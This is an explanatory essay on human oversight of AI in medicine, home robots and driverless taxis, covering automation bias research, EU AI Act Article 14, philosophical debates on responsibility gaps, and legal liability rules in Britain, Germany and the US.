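Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in *JAMA* in August 2026 that AI alone may soon give better care than doctors using AI, at least for some tasks. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) notes their caveat that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, and discloses that one author runs an AI health company and another invests in that company and in OpenAI. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the head of the American Medical Association replied that physicians "have to be in the loop" because health care is for people. That is a reason to value doctors, but it doesn't address their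 effect on accuracy.

The essay is probably right about narrow tasks in which AI is clearly stronger and has all the relevant information. But a written case contains only what someone thought worth recording, and may leave out the important symptom that a real patient mentions on her way out. A doctor who slightly lowered average accuracy could still be worth having if she prevented a few disasters, which depends on how well people catch rare mistakes.

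### Why people miss a machine's rare mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

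Training doesn't remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after 20 hours of training on AI, including how to question its output. All could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors given correct suggestions scored 84.9 percent, while those given suggestions with deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

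Warnings can help doctors who use AI suggestions. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, half of 72 doctors saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and a traffic light based on three other models' ratings of each suggestion. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. But half the suggestions were wrong, far more than in any program worth using. With a more accurate program, the light would nearly always be green, and doctors might stop looking at it.

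Explanations help less reliably. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, while Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over people working alone when the AI's output included an explanation. Both findings could be true if explanations make people follow the AI more often, which helps when the AI is right. Automation bias also gets worse when advice is harder to check.

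Doctors don't always copy machines, though. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, specialists received reports from a chatbot that had interviewed their patients. Their notes showed no detectable difference from those of specialists without the reports. This is evidence against blind copying in that clinic, but the study didn't test how specialists would respond to a wrong report.

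Rare errors are even harder to catch, because people stop expecting them. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when one image in a hundred did.

Reviewers also change decisions that were right. Suppose a reviewer catches 80 percent of a program's errors and wrongly changes 1 percent of its correct decisions. Over 10,000 decisions, the results would be:

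| Program's errors | Errors caught | New errors by the reviewer | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 95 | 195 |
| 100 | 80 | 99 | 119 |
| 10 | 8 | 100 | 102 |

The same reviewer greatly improves a poor program and makes an excellent one ten times worse. This comparison treats all errors as equally bad, but an operator can make the reviewer's mistakes less harmful by limiting what she may do. If she can only pause a renewal and send the patient to a doctor, her 99 mistakes in the middle row cause delays, while the 80 errors she catches might have caused bleeds. Her task is also easier, because she only has to recognise that something looks wrong, not work out the right answer.

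Operators should measure how many errors their reviewers catch. Airport security systems insert pictures of weapons into X-rays of bags to see whether screeners notice. A prescription company could do the same with invented patients, and a taxi operator could send its remote staff recorded scenes for which it already knows the correct response.

### Oversight that protects the machine

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for a system they could barely control. A car's crumple zone protects the passengers by absorbing the force of a crash. In Elish's cases, blaming the nearest human protects the technology and its maker.

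One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude. They made serious mistakes, but automation had also left them with little practice at this, and they had to take over when the aircraft was hardest to fly. Public discussion concentrated on pilot error.

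A home robot's alerts could shift blame onto a relative. If a daughter sleeps through a real alert after many false ones, the manufacturer can say it informed the responsible person. A fair investigator would ask whether she could realistically have prevented the harm, given what she knew and how often the robot had alerted her before.

Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. In his view, the policies also legitimise faulty systems, because an agency can answer any objection by pointing to the official who has the final say. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before using the algorithm.

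The Swedish breast screening trial shows that a well-designed division of work can pass such a test. Green's proposal would mainly affect companies and agencies that have never checked whether human oversight improves their results.

### What Article 14 requires, and when

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Kandikatla and Radeljić quote the article's aim to "prevent or minimize the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Oversight measures must suit the system's risk, autonomy and context, so Article 14 does not require a person to approve every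 decision.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the AI Act lists, such as software that decides which emergency patients to treat first, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need an independent safety assessment under other EU laws.

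Under the AI Act's 2024 text, Article 14 reaches the three domains unevenly:

- **Medicine.** It covers most software that diagnoses patients or chooses their treatment, because such software usually needs independent assessment as a medical device.
- **Homes.** It covers a robot if machinery law requires an independent assessment of its AI safety functions. Many simpler robots fall outside it.
- **Traffic.** It does not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules. The European Commission must take its requirements into account when it writes new rules for them.

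Lawmakers can change this division, and in December 2025 the Commission proposed treating medical devices more like cars.

Chiodo and colleagues criticise Article 14 for not distinguishing between very different kinds of human involvement. Someone with only a stop button and someone who helps shape each decision can both count as overseers. Article 14 mentions automation bias only to require that overseers can remain aware of it. The doctors in Pakistan still followed bad advice after 20 hours of training.

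### Can a driverless taxi be under meaningful human control?

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) proposed an account of meaningful human control that does not depend on anyone watching the system. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain its two conditions in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. **Tracking** requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to change if those reasons changed. **Tracing** requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and be in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

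The reasons can be immediate or more distant. A self-driving car may track the immediate reasons by braking perfectly for every pedestrian, but fail to track a more distant one, such as its user's aim of arriving safely rather than quickly.

A regulator can test tracking by changing one reason at a time. If a child appears beside a parked van, the taxi should slow down. If a police officer closes the road, the taxi should not enter it. Waymo's crash record suggests its cars respond well to ordinary reasons for braking and steering. But NHTSA's complaint that driverless cars ignored flares and blocked ambulances suggests some do not respond to the reasons that matter at an emergency scene. Stopping in front of an ambulance defeats the purpose of a traffic rule even when the stop is legal.

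To satisfy the tracing condition, an operator could name a safety director who approves each software release. She would have to know the crash rates, the known faults and the operating conditions, and have the power to ground the fleet. If twenty teams each understood one part and nobody could judge the whole system, her approval would not be enough. A passenger asleep in the back could not satisfy the condition either.

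Neither condition requires live supervision. Baum and colleagues point out that monitoring is the hardest part of supervision to do well over time. For software agents, they describe an alternative in which people decide in advance what rules and limits the system must follow and when it must call a human, then inspect its records and revise the rules. For a driverless taxi, this would mean strict operating limits, clear rules for when the car must stop or call for help, and regular study of its logs. A driverless taxi could therefore satisfy both conditions, although fleets that mishandle emergency scenes do not yet fully satisfy tracking.

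Critics can reply that this stretches the word "control". A director who approved the software earlier can't help a pedestrian in front of the taxi, and nobody can overrule the car in the second before it hits him. Defenders can answer that the director can correct the behaviour of thousands of cars overnight, which no driver could do. This gives her real power over the fleet, but it doesn't let anyone stop this particular collision.

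The account also leaves open whose reasons count. A manufacturer could claim that its cars track human reasons even if they respond to passengers' wish to save time but ignore cyclists' wish for more room. Regulators would have to specify which reasons count and include those of people outside the car.

Jovana Davidovic (2023) argues that people want human control for several purposes, including safety, responsibility and dignity, and that each purpose requires control over different things. For safety, testing a car and giving a director the power to take it off the road may work better than having a bored supervisor watch it. Someone who believes that only a person may make a decision that could kill will reject both arrangements, because no one has considered the pedestrian in front of the car.

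## Finding who is morally responsible for harm

When a driverless taxi kills a pedestrian and nobody could have stopped that particular collision, it is unclear whether anyone is morally responsible for the death. Some philosophers think there may be nobody to hold responsible when a machine has learned its own behaviour.

### The argument that nobody is responsible

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from how people usually assign responsibility for machines and other products. If a man burns down his house with an ordinary candle, he is responsible, because he knew how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias thinks learning machines fit neither pattern. In one of his examples, a robot pet that can adjust its own walk discovers that galloping saves battery power, and then it runs into a small child. The parents did not know it would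 gallop, and nobody at the manufacturer programmed it to. His argument has five steps:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for a harm only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control to avoid it.
2. A machine that learns in use develops behaviour that its makers and users can neither foresee nor control.
3. So they are not responsible for the harm this behaviour causes.
4. The machine is not responsible either.
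5. So nobody is.

Most of the article supports step 2. A programmer who writes every instruction can find the faulty line and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read as rules, so engineers can only test how it behaves. If it also learns by trial and error while in use, some mistakes are an unavoidable part of how it improves. Matthias assumes step 4 without arguing for it. In 2007 Robert Sparrow argued along similar lines that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because it would be unjust to hold the programmer, the commander or the machine responsible for a war crime.

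Step 2 is less convincing for a product that does not learn after release, because the company can test the exact version that patients or passengers will encounter.

Matthias also requires too much foresight for responsibility. He says in a footnote that knowing how often a machine performs well does not help, because a statistic is no guarantee against errors. But responsibility does not require a guarantee. A brewery that knows one bottle in 10,000 will burst can be responsible for selling them, even though it cannot tell which one will burst. Similarly, the makers of the eye-screening software that missed 13 of every 100 people with the disease could not know which people it would miss. They are still responsible for deciding that this rate was acceptable, though their decision may have been correct. Matthias's argument is strongest for kinds of harm that even careful testing would not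 have revealed.

### Four gaps after one misdiagnosis

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that there are four separate gaps, only one of which concerns blame. An invented case can show all four. A company updates its eye-screening software to reduce false alarms. At a rural clinic, the new version clears a baker with diabetes whom the old version would have referred to a specialist. A year later, he has lost most of the sight in one eye. Investigators find that the new version does badly on the slightly dark images from the clinic's old camera.

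A culpability gap exists if nobody deserves blame for a harm. The engineers improved the average accuracy, the testers followed their protocol and the clinic installed what the company sent, so each has a reasonable excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that large organisations had this "problem of many hands" long before AI.

The baker asks the nurse why the software cleared him, and she cannot tell him. Even the engineers may only be able to say that his image scored below the cut-off. This is a moral accountability gap, in which people can no longer explain to one another what they did and why.

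Public accountability is the duty of officials to explain themselves to the public. If a public health service bought the software, elected representatives may ask why it accepted automatic updates. The officials have no good answer if the contract lets the company keep its test results secret.

Active responsibility is about preventing harm, so this gap arose before the baker's test. The product manager thought that her job was to reduce false alarms and that old cameras were the regulator's concern. Someone else in the company may have known that the cameras needed checking but lacked the training to do it or the courage to delay a release.

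Closing one gap can leave the others open. Software that explained its results would help the nurse, but the explanation might come too late to save anyone's sight. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a manager who knowingly puts an unpredictable car on the road can be to blame for that decision, even if nobody can explain what the car did.

### Blame, answers and repair

The baker could want three things. He might want to blame someone, which is fair only if that person did wrong without a good excuse. He might want an explanation, which someone who had a part in what happened owes him. Or he might want repair, such as money, treatment or help running his bakery.

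A person can have a duty to make up for harm without being to blame for it. A careful guest who trips on a loose rug and breaks a vase has done nothing wrong, and it would be unkind to be angry with her. She should still say what happened, and most people would expect her to offer to replace the vase. Two people can argue for a long time about who is "responsible" for harm caused by a machine if one means who is to blame and the other means who should make up for the harm.

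### Denying the gap

Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* divides those who replied to Matthias into those who doubt that the responsibility gap exists, those who accept that it exists but are not very concerned, and those who accept that it exists and are concerned.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. His argument, as Danaher (2022) explains it in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, is that either some person behind the machine is responsible, so there is no gap, or nobody is a suitable target for blame, so the demand for a culprit is a mistake and nothing is missing.

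This argument is persuasive about blame, because the baker's anger does not make anyone a wrongdoer if everyone involved took proper care. But he may still lack an explanation. People chose to let software decide whether he saw a specialist, and he can reasonably ask them why it failed, even before anyone knows whether they did wrong.

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp (2023) also deny that there is a responsibility gap. They think each harm is either blameless or the indirect fault of people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. They see the real problem as a lack of control. A machine should keep its risks to a morally acceptable level, and when it doesn't, they call this a control gap.

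One advantage of this view is that investigators can measure risk. Suppose the old software missed 13 of every 100 sick patients photographed with the clinic's camera, and the new version misses 30. The update has made a known danger much worse, whether or not anyone deserves blame. But investigators cannot tell from these figures whose job it was to check the camera. And even a machine with an acceptable risk will hurt some people, who will want an explanation.

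A later article by Veluwenkamp, *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), proposes replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. This distinction is useful because problems of knowledge and problems of control need different remedies. If nobody knows who decided to skip the old camera, the company needs better records, whereas if the clinic could not refuse a bad update, the clinic needs more control over updates.

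### Accepting the gap

Peter Königs (2022) asks why a responsibility gap would be bad, and doubts that its consequences justify much concern. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think they are serious, because people who can always excuse themselves have less reason to be careful and victims are less likely to receive compensation. The public may also look for a scapegoat.

A state can deal with much of this without blaming anyone, for example by suspending licences and requiring companies to insure against harm. Scapegoating is harder to prevent, because a victim who gets money but no explanation of what happened may well blame whoever was nearest.

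*"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (Champagne, 2025) argues, in reply to Königs, that responsibility gaps are worth worrying about. Robots can decide as adults do but cannot feel as adults do, so they never suffer from the bad results of their decisions. That is a good reason to make the company, which can change the robot, bear those results.

Danaher goes further than Königs and argues that some responsibility gaps are good because of tragic choices, in which someone cannot meet one serious obligation without failing another. For example, a doctor who can save only one of two patients will fail someone she had a duty to save, and may feel guilty for years. A machine could make the choice without suffering. But handing it the choice relieves the doctor only if nobody then holds her responsible for the outcome, so the gap is part of the benefit.

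Danaher limits this to reliable systems and choices that really are tragic, and he warns that people who delegate too often may lose practice at moral judgment. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that hospital managers who let a machine allocate their budget remain as responsible as if they had done it themselves. Danaher answers that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the choice that follows is painful, as when two sides in a dispute agree to an arbitrator.

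He seems right that nobody should blame the doctor for the patient she could not save. But somebody decided whether the software would take each patient's life expectancy into account, and the patient's family can still ask that person to explain the decision.

Companies could also abuse Danaher's argument by presenting ordinary decisions as tragic ones. Danaher discusses Facebook, which pointed to the complexity of its advertising algorithm when critics held it responsible for antisemitic advertisements. He thinks people should openly discuss whether a choice is tragic before they delegate it. The baker's case would not qualify as tragic, because checking the old camera might have delayed the update by a week, but no other patient would have lost his sight as a result.

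### Taking responsibility

Maximilian Kiener (2022) assumes for the sake of argument that responsibility gaps exist, and proposes that people can close them by choice. Kiener thinks that, much as a patient can make an operation permissible by consenting to it, a person can become answerable for a machine's harm by declaring that she will answer for it, even after the harm has happened. She does not have to accept punishment. Kiener rejects an earlier proposal that a military commander should accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever her autonomous weapons do.

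The company's medical director could give the baker something a cheque could not by visiting him, saying that she answers for the software and telling him what went wrong. But depending on volunteers is risky. The person who knows most may keep quiet on a lawyer's advice, or the company may put forward a junior manager as a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for an update he had no say in. The company should therefore make answering for the software part of a senior job before release, and give whoever holds that job access to the test results and the power to withdraw an update.

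In a 2024 article, Kiener argues that people can be answerable for harm even when they were not at fault. AI would then leave victims with too many answerable people rather than too few. The clinic could send the baker to the company, the company to the regulator and the regulator back to the clinic, so he needs one person whose job is to get the whole answer.

### Whether a company can be to blame

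The usual objection to blaming a company when no individual seems to have done much wrong is that a company has "no soul to blame and no body to kick", a phrase that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci quote. It cannot feel guilty, and a fine may hurt shareholders and staff who had nothing to do with the harm.

But a company can make a decision that none of its members would have made alone. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes a voting puzzle that shows how. In the case of the eye software, three managers might vote separately on whether an update is accurate enough, works on every camera and has clear instructions. Each manager thinks the update fails a different one of these tests. The update therefore passes every test by two votes to one, and the company releases it even though all three managers consider it unfit.

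Each manager can truthfully say she thought the update should not go out. But the company chose the voting rule, and it can admit the mistake and change the rule. Blaming the company is a way to demand that it do both, which makes sense even if a company has no feelings. Blaming the company should not protect individuals who did wrong. When Cruise failed to report fully how its car had dragged a pedestrian, the company deserved blame, and so did anyone who deliberately left facts out of the report.

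Some companies promise in advance to pay for harm. In 2015 Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, said the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself. Such a promise could spare an injured cyclist years of argument about money, but she would not learn from it why the car hit her or whether it will hit someone else.

Many victims want more than compensation. Charles Vincent and colleagues (1994) surveyed 227 patients and relatives who were taking legal action over medical injuries. They also wanted an explanation, for staff or the organisation to be held to account, and to prevent the same thing happening to others. People who sue may not be typical of victims, but a settlement in which a company pays, admits nothing and requires silence would leave many of these demands unmet. A rich company may also find it cheaper to keep paying than to fix the fault,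 as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn. Other victims want only the money, and they should not have to listen to an apology to get it.

### Holding the machine responsible

A few writers challenge Matthias's fourth step. According to Danaher, Christian List thinks some AI systems could bear a form of moral and legal responsibility, much as organisations do. *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (Tigard, 2021) considers which ways of holding people responsible could also apply to machines, though Tigard does not think AI is enough like humans to bear the same kinds of responsibility.

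In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) make a practical case for holding an AI system itself accountable, whether or not it is conscious. Maritime law lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay for damage, because the owner may be far away or hidden behind shell companies. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and is still running years after its owner has died. If it then harms someone, a court could seize its money or its software.

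Making a machine itself liable could be a sensible way to pay the victims of an ownerless system. But driverless taxis and prescription software have owners, and in those cases it could do harm, because a company might assign its debts to a machine with very little money. Seizing a machine also gives the victim no answer for the harm. Software can produce a moving apology, but its developers would still have to find the fault and correct it.

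### Working through an accident

An investigator can ask four questions about any accident:

1. **Who could have foreseen it?** It is enough that someone could have foreseen harm of this kind. She need not have known the victim, the day or the exact fault.
2. **Who could have prevented it?** A person who could have both foreseen and prevented the harm is a candidate for blame, unless she has a good excuse.
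3. **Who profited?** Profit does not prove fault, but it is a reason to help repair the harm, since it is unfair to leave the injured person with the cost of other people's gain.
4. **Who can explain it?** Whoever can explain it and had a part in it owes the victim an answer.

In the baker's case, the answers might be these:

| | Could have foreseen it | Could have prevented it | Profited | Can explain it |
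|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | Yes, it knew which cameras its customers used | Yes, by testing each one | Yes | Yes, it has both versions |
| Clinic managers | No, the company did not mention the change | No, updates were automatic | Slightly, through saved staff time | Only which version ran |
| Nurse | No | No | No | Only what she did and told him |
| Regulator | Yes, in general terms | Yes, by requiring tests before updates | No | Only why it allowed untested updates |

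The company is the main candidate for blame, and should also explain what happened and pay compensation. The regulator owes the public an explanation and may share the blame. The nurse owes the baker only an honest account of the visit. If the company had tested the old camera thoroughly and the fault had appeared only with a rare eye condition that no test set contained, perhaps nobody would be to blame, but the company would still owe the baker an explanation and help.

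When nobody can explain an accident, or nobody could have prevented it, the investigator should ask who allowed that situation to arise. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility. They illustrate it with two factories that each hold 20 kilograms of a pollutant, near a river where 15 kilograms would kill the fish. The first factory's owner dumps his load, and the second, who knows this, does the same. By their definition, a person is responsible for the deaths only if he could have guaranteed that the fish lived. The first owner could not, because the second might have dumped anyway, and by the second owner's turn it was too late. But if the first owner had held back, the second could have saved the fish by doing the same, and would have been responsible for killing them if he dumped his load. The first owner could therefore have prevented a situation in which nobody is responsible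 for the deaths, so he is responsible for that situation.

Most people would blame both owners, so the definition is too narrow for everyday use. The idea of second-order responsibility is still helpful. A company that sends out updates automatically, without test results, prevents any clinic from being responsible for accepting a bad one. A regulator that licenses driverless taxis without requiring them to keep logs may make crashes impossible to explain.

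These questions also help keep the nearest operator from becoming a moral crumple zone. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, Longo (2026) considers this outcome likely unless an organisation has set out who is accountable for what. In Austin, a Waymo passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it a wrong reply. If the car had hit a child, the worker would have had to answer for that reply, and the company for what the worker could see on the screen, how it had trained the worker, and why a single wrong reply was enough to send the car past the bus.

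## Assigning legal liability and securing a remedy

If the Waymo in Austin had hit a child beside the school bus, a court could have ordered the company to pay for her treatment without deciding who was morally to blame. In a liability case, courts decide the narrower questions of who must bear the loss and what the injured person has to prove first.

### What a victim has to prove

Suppose a driverless taxi turns right on a dark evening and hits a woman crossing on a green signal, breaking her leg. She needs an operation and cannot work for three months. Depending on the country, she could bring up to three kinds of claim.

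| Basis of the claim | What she must prove | What she need not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Fault (negligence) | Someone was careless, and the carelessness broke her leg | That the car was defective |
| Product liability | The car was defective, and the defect broke her leg | That anyone was careless |
| Strict liability for the vehicle | The vehicle caused the accident | Carelessness or a defect |

An injured person can often easily show that a human driver was at fault, for example by failing to look before turning. If the car had no driver, she has to find carelessness earlier, perhaps in how engineers tested right turns at night. A product claim doesn't require her to prove carelessness, but one collision does not prove a defect, since even a car much safer than human drivers will sometimes hit someone. She will probably need an expert witness with access to the car's logs. Strict liability,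 a legal duty to compensate without proof of fault, removes most of this work.

A driverless fleet held strictly liable can still pay fewer claims than human drivers who are liable only when careless. This weakens the objection manufacturers can make that strict liability penalises a machine that is safer than a person. Suppose human drivers injure 100 people a year in a city, and courts would find the driver careless in 70 of those cases. If a driverless fleet covering the same distance injures 30 people, it has to compensate all of them, but that is still fewer than half as many claims. The fleet would be at a disadvantage only if it injured more than 70 people, and Waymo's reported reductions in injury crashes are far larger than the 30% needed to avoid that.

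### Britain: the insurer pays first

Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the people it injures. The pedestrian does not have to prove that the software was faulty or that an engineer was careless. If the taxi's owner had failed to install a safety-critical update, the insurer would still have to pay her, though it might recover the money from the owner. After paying her, the insurer can also claim against anyone else who is liable, such as the manufacturer.

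Her own carelessness reduces the award. If her losses were £40,000 and a court found her 25 percent responsible, she would receive £30,000. The word "caused" is more open to dispute. It includes accidents that the vehicle only partly caused, but the Act does not define causation. If she had run out from behind a bus and no driver could have stopped, the insurer might argue that the taxi did not cause the accident.

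The Act covers a vehicle only if the transport secretary has listed it as able to drive itself safely and it is in a mode in which nobody is controlling it or needs to monitor it. The second condition is a problem for passengers in London's first robotaxis and the people around them, because the cars have a licensed driver ready to intervene. Uber began offering these rides on 3 September 2026, in cars with software from the British company Wayve. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that the cars run under ordinary private hire licences and that the new permit route for driverless services was unused.

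The British government's guidance, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), treats the safety driver in such trials as responsible for the vehicle, which is therefore not "self-driving". *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), an article by the law firm Anthony Gold, concludes that having a safety driver could exclude the insurer's strict liability in most cases. Whether it does would depend on what the driver has to do as well as on her presence in the seat.

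If a supervised taxi broke the pedestrian's leg, she would therefore probably have to prove fault. That would be easy if the safety driver had watched the car roll towards the crossing for three seconds. But if the software swerved half a second before the impact, the driver may have done nothing wrong. The pedestrian would then need a claim against the manufacturer or Wayve, perhaps under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, where it is unsettled whether software alone counts as a product. The safety driver's presence could therefore leave her worse off. Parliament could fix this by making the insurer liable whenever the automated system is engaged, even if someone is supervising it.

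The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out who is responsible to the regulator. Ministers plan to bring it fully into force in the second half of 2027.

| Role | Who fills it | Responsible for |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | Usually the developer or manufacturer | How the car drives |
| Licensed operator | The company that oversees journeys with no responsible person aboard | Maintenance, insurance and responding to problems |
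| User-in-charge | The person in the driving seat of a car that drives itself for part of a trip | Staying fit to take over, insurance, loads and children's seat belts |

Passengers in a driverless taxi have no responsibility for how it drives. A company can commit a crime by giving the regulator false safety information or by withholding safety information. Until the Act is fully in force, driverless pilot schemes depend on the 2018 law. The guidance in *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) requires operators to have insurance that covers the insurer's strict liability, to record driving data, and to report incidents such as collisions within 24 hours of learning of them.

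Claims will often depend on such data. *Clearing the road ahead*, a commentary by the law firm DWF, notes that insurers need time-stamped records showing whether the car was driving itself. Without them, an insurer could dispute whether the 2018 Act applies.

### Germany: the keeper pays

Under section 7 of Germany's Road Traffic Act, the keeper of a vehicle is strictly liable to anyone injured by its operation, regardless of who is driving, so the British problem with safety drivers does not arise. The keeper is whoever runs the vehicle at their own expense and controls its use, which for a taxi fleet is normally the operating company. The pedestrian has to prove only that the taxi broke her leg while it was in operation, and she can claim directly from the keeper's insurer.

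The keeper is not liable if force majeure, an extraordinary outside event that nobody could have prevented, caused the accident. A software fault is unlikely to qualify, because it comes from the vehicle itself. The pedestrian's own carelessness can reduce her compensation, but children under ten are not usually responsible for their part in a motor accident. For autonomous driving, the keeper's strict liability for deaths and injuries is capped at €10 million per accident, twice the ordinary limit. Victims can claim more only by proving fault or a defect.

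The law also requires each driverless car to have a technical supervisor, a person outside the car who can switch it off and approve manoeuvres it proposes when it cannot continue on its own. She does not have to watch it constantly. If she carelessly approves a manoeuvre that injures someone, she may be personally liable, but the keeper must insure her too. The insurance protects her from financial ruin, but she could still be made a scapegoat. The keeper must also store data about accidents, near misses and the supervisor's interventions.

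### The United States: proving carelessness or a defect

In the United States, state law governs most injury claims, and the pedestrian would usually have to prove carelessness or a defect. She could accuse the operator of specific mistakes, such as a remote worker giving a wrong answer or staff failing to clean a sensor. Reports of earlier near misses during the same kind of turn would greatly help her case by showing that the company knew of the danger.

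The rules vary considerably between three states where driverless taxis operate.

| | California | Texas | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator under traffic law when nobody is driving | The person who engages the system | The owner of the driving system | The driving system itself |
| Proving a defective design | Once she shows that the design injured her, the maker may have to prove that its benefits outweigh its risks | She must usually prove that a safer alternative design was available | She can argue that the car was less safe than consumers expect |
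| Award if she lost $100,000 but was 60 percent to blame | $40,000 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Required liability insurance | $5 million | The state's ordinary minimum, $30,000 per injured person | $1 million |

The Texas insurance minimum might not cover her operation, although a large operator could pay the rest itself. Florida's rule raises a different problem because software has no money. Legal Reader points out that the state's insurance requirements do not settle whether the manufacturer, the technology provider or the operator is liable. Florida courts have long made car owners liable for careless driving by people they allow to use their cars. The courts could extend this liability to owners who let software drive, but it is uncertain whether they will.

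William Widen and Philip Koopman have proposed a simpler rule for the whole country. A court would make the manufacturer pay if a human who drove as the car did would have been careless. The pedestrian could then rely on a video of the turn instead of hiring someone to examine the software. A woman who has driven for thirty years without an accident still has to pay if she carelessly hits someone, and it is hard to see why a manufacturer should be able to defend itself by showing that its cars have a much better overall record than human drivers.

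### A traffic offence without a driver

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for making an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, a California officer who observes an alleged traffic violation by a driverless car may issue a notice to the manufacturer and tell the car's remote operator that the notice is coming. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars, describes this procedure in its *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026).

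The notice carries no fine, according to the car website Wheelfront, but the company must report the details of the incident. The DMV then investigates and decides what the company must fix. If the company cannot fix it, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, according to a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2026).

The notice carries no fine, but a few hundred dollars would hardly affect a company with thousands of taxis, even though it can make a person drive more carefully. Losing its permit would affect the company far more, because the whole fleet would have to stop. A more serious weakness is that an officer has to see the violation, and the outcome then depends on whether one department, the DMV, is willing to act. The DMV should publish how many notices each company receives per million miles and what it did about them. The injured pedestrian gets no money from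 the notice, but the investigation may lead her lawyer to useful evidence.

Texas can treat the owner of the driving system as the offender. Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the regulator will be able to impose financial penalties, compliance orders and redress orders on the company responsible for the car. The Act also protects a user-in-charge from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, though this protection was not yet in force when Parliament passed the Act.

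### The $243 million verdict against Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver assistance switched on. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the victims, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that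 the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

Tesla has appealed. In November, the company argued that McGee's recklessness, not any defect, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo say the jury heard enough evidence to find that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that the car was defective (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

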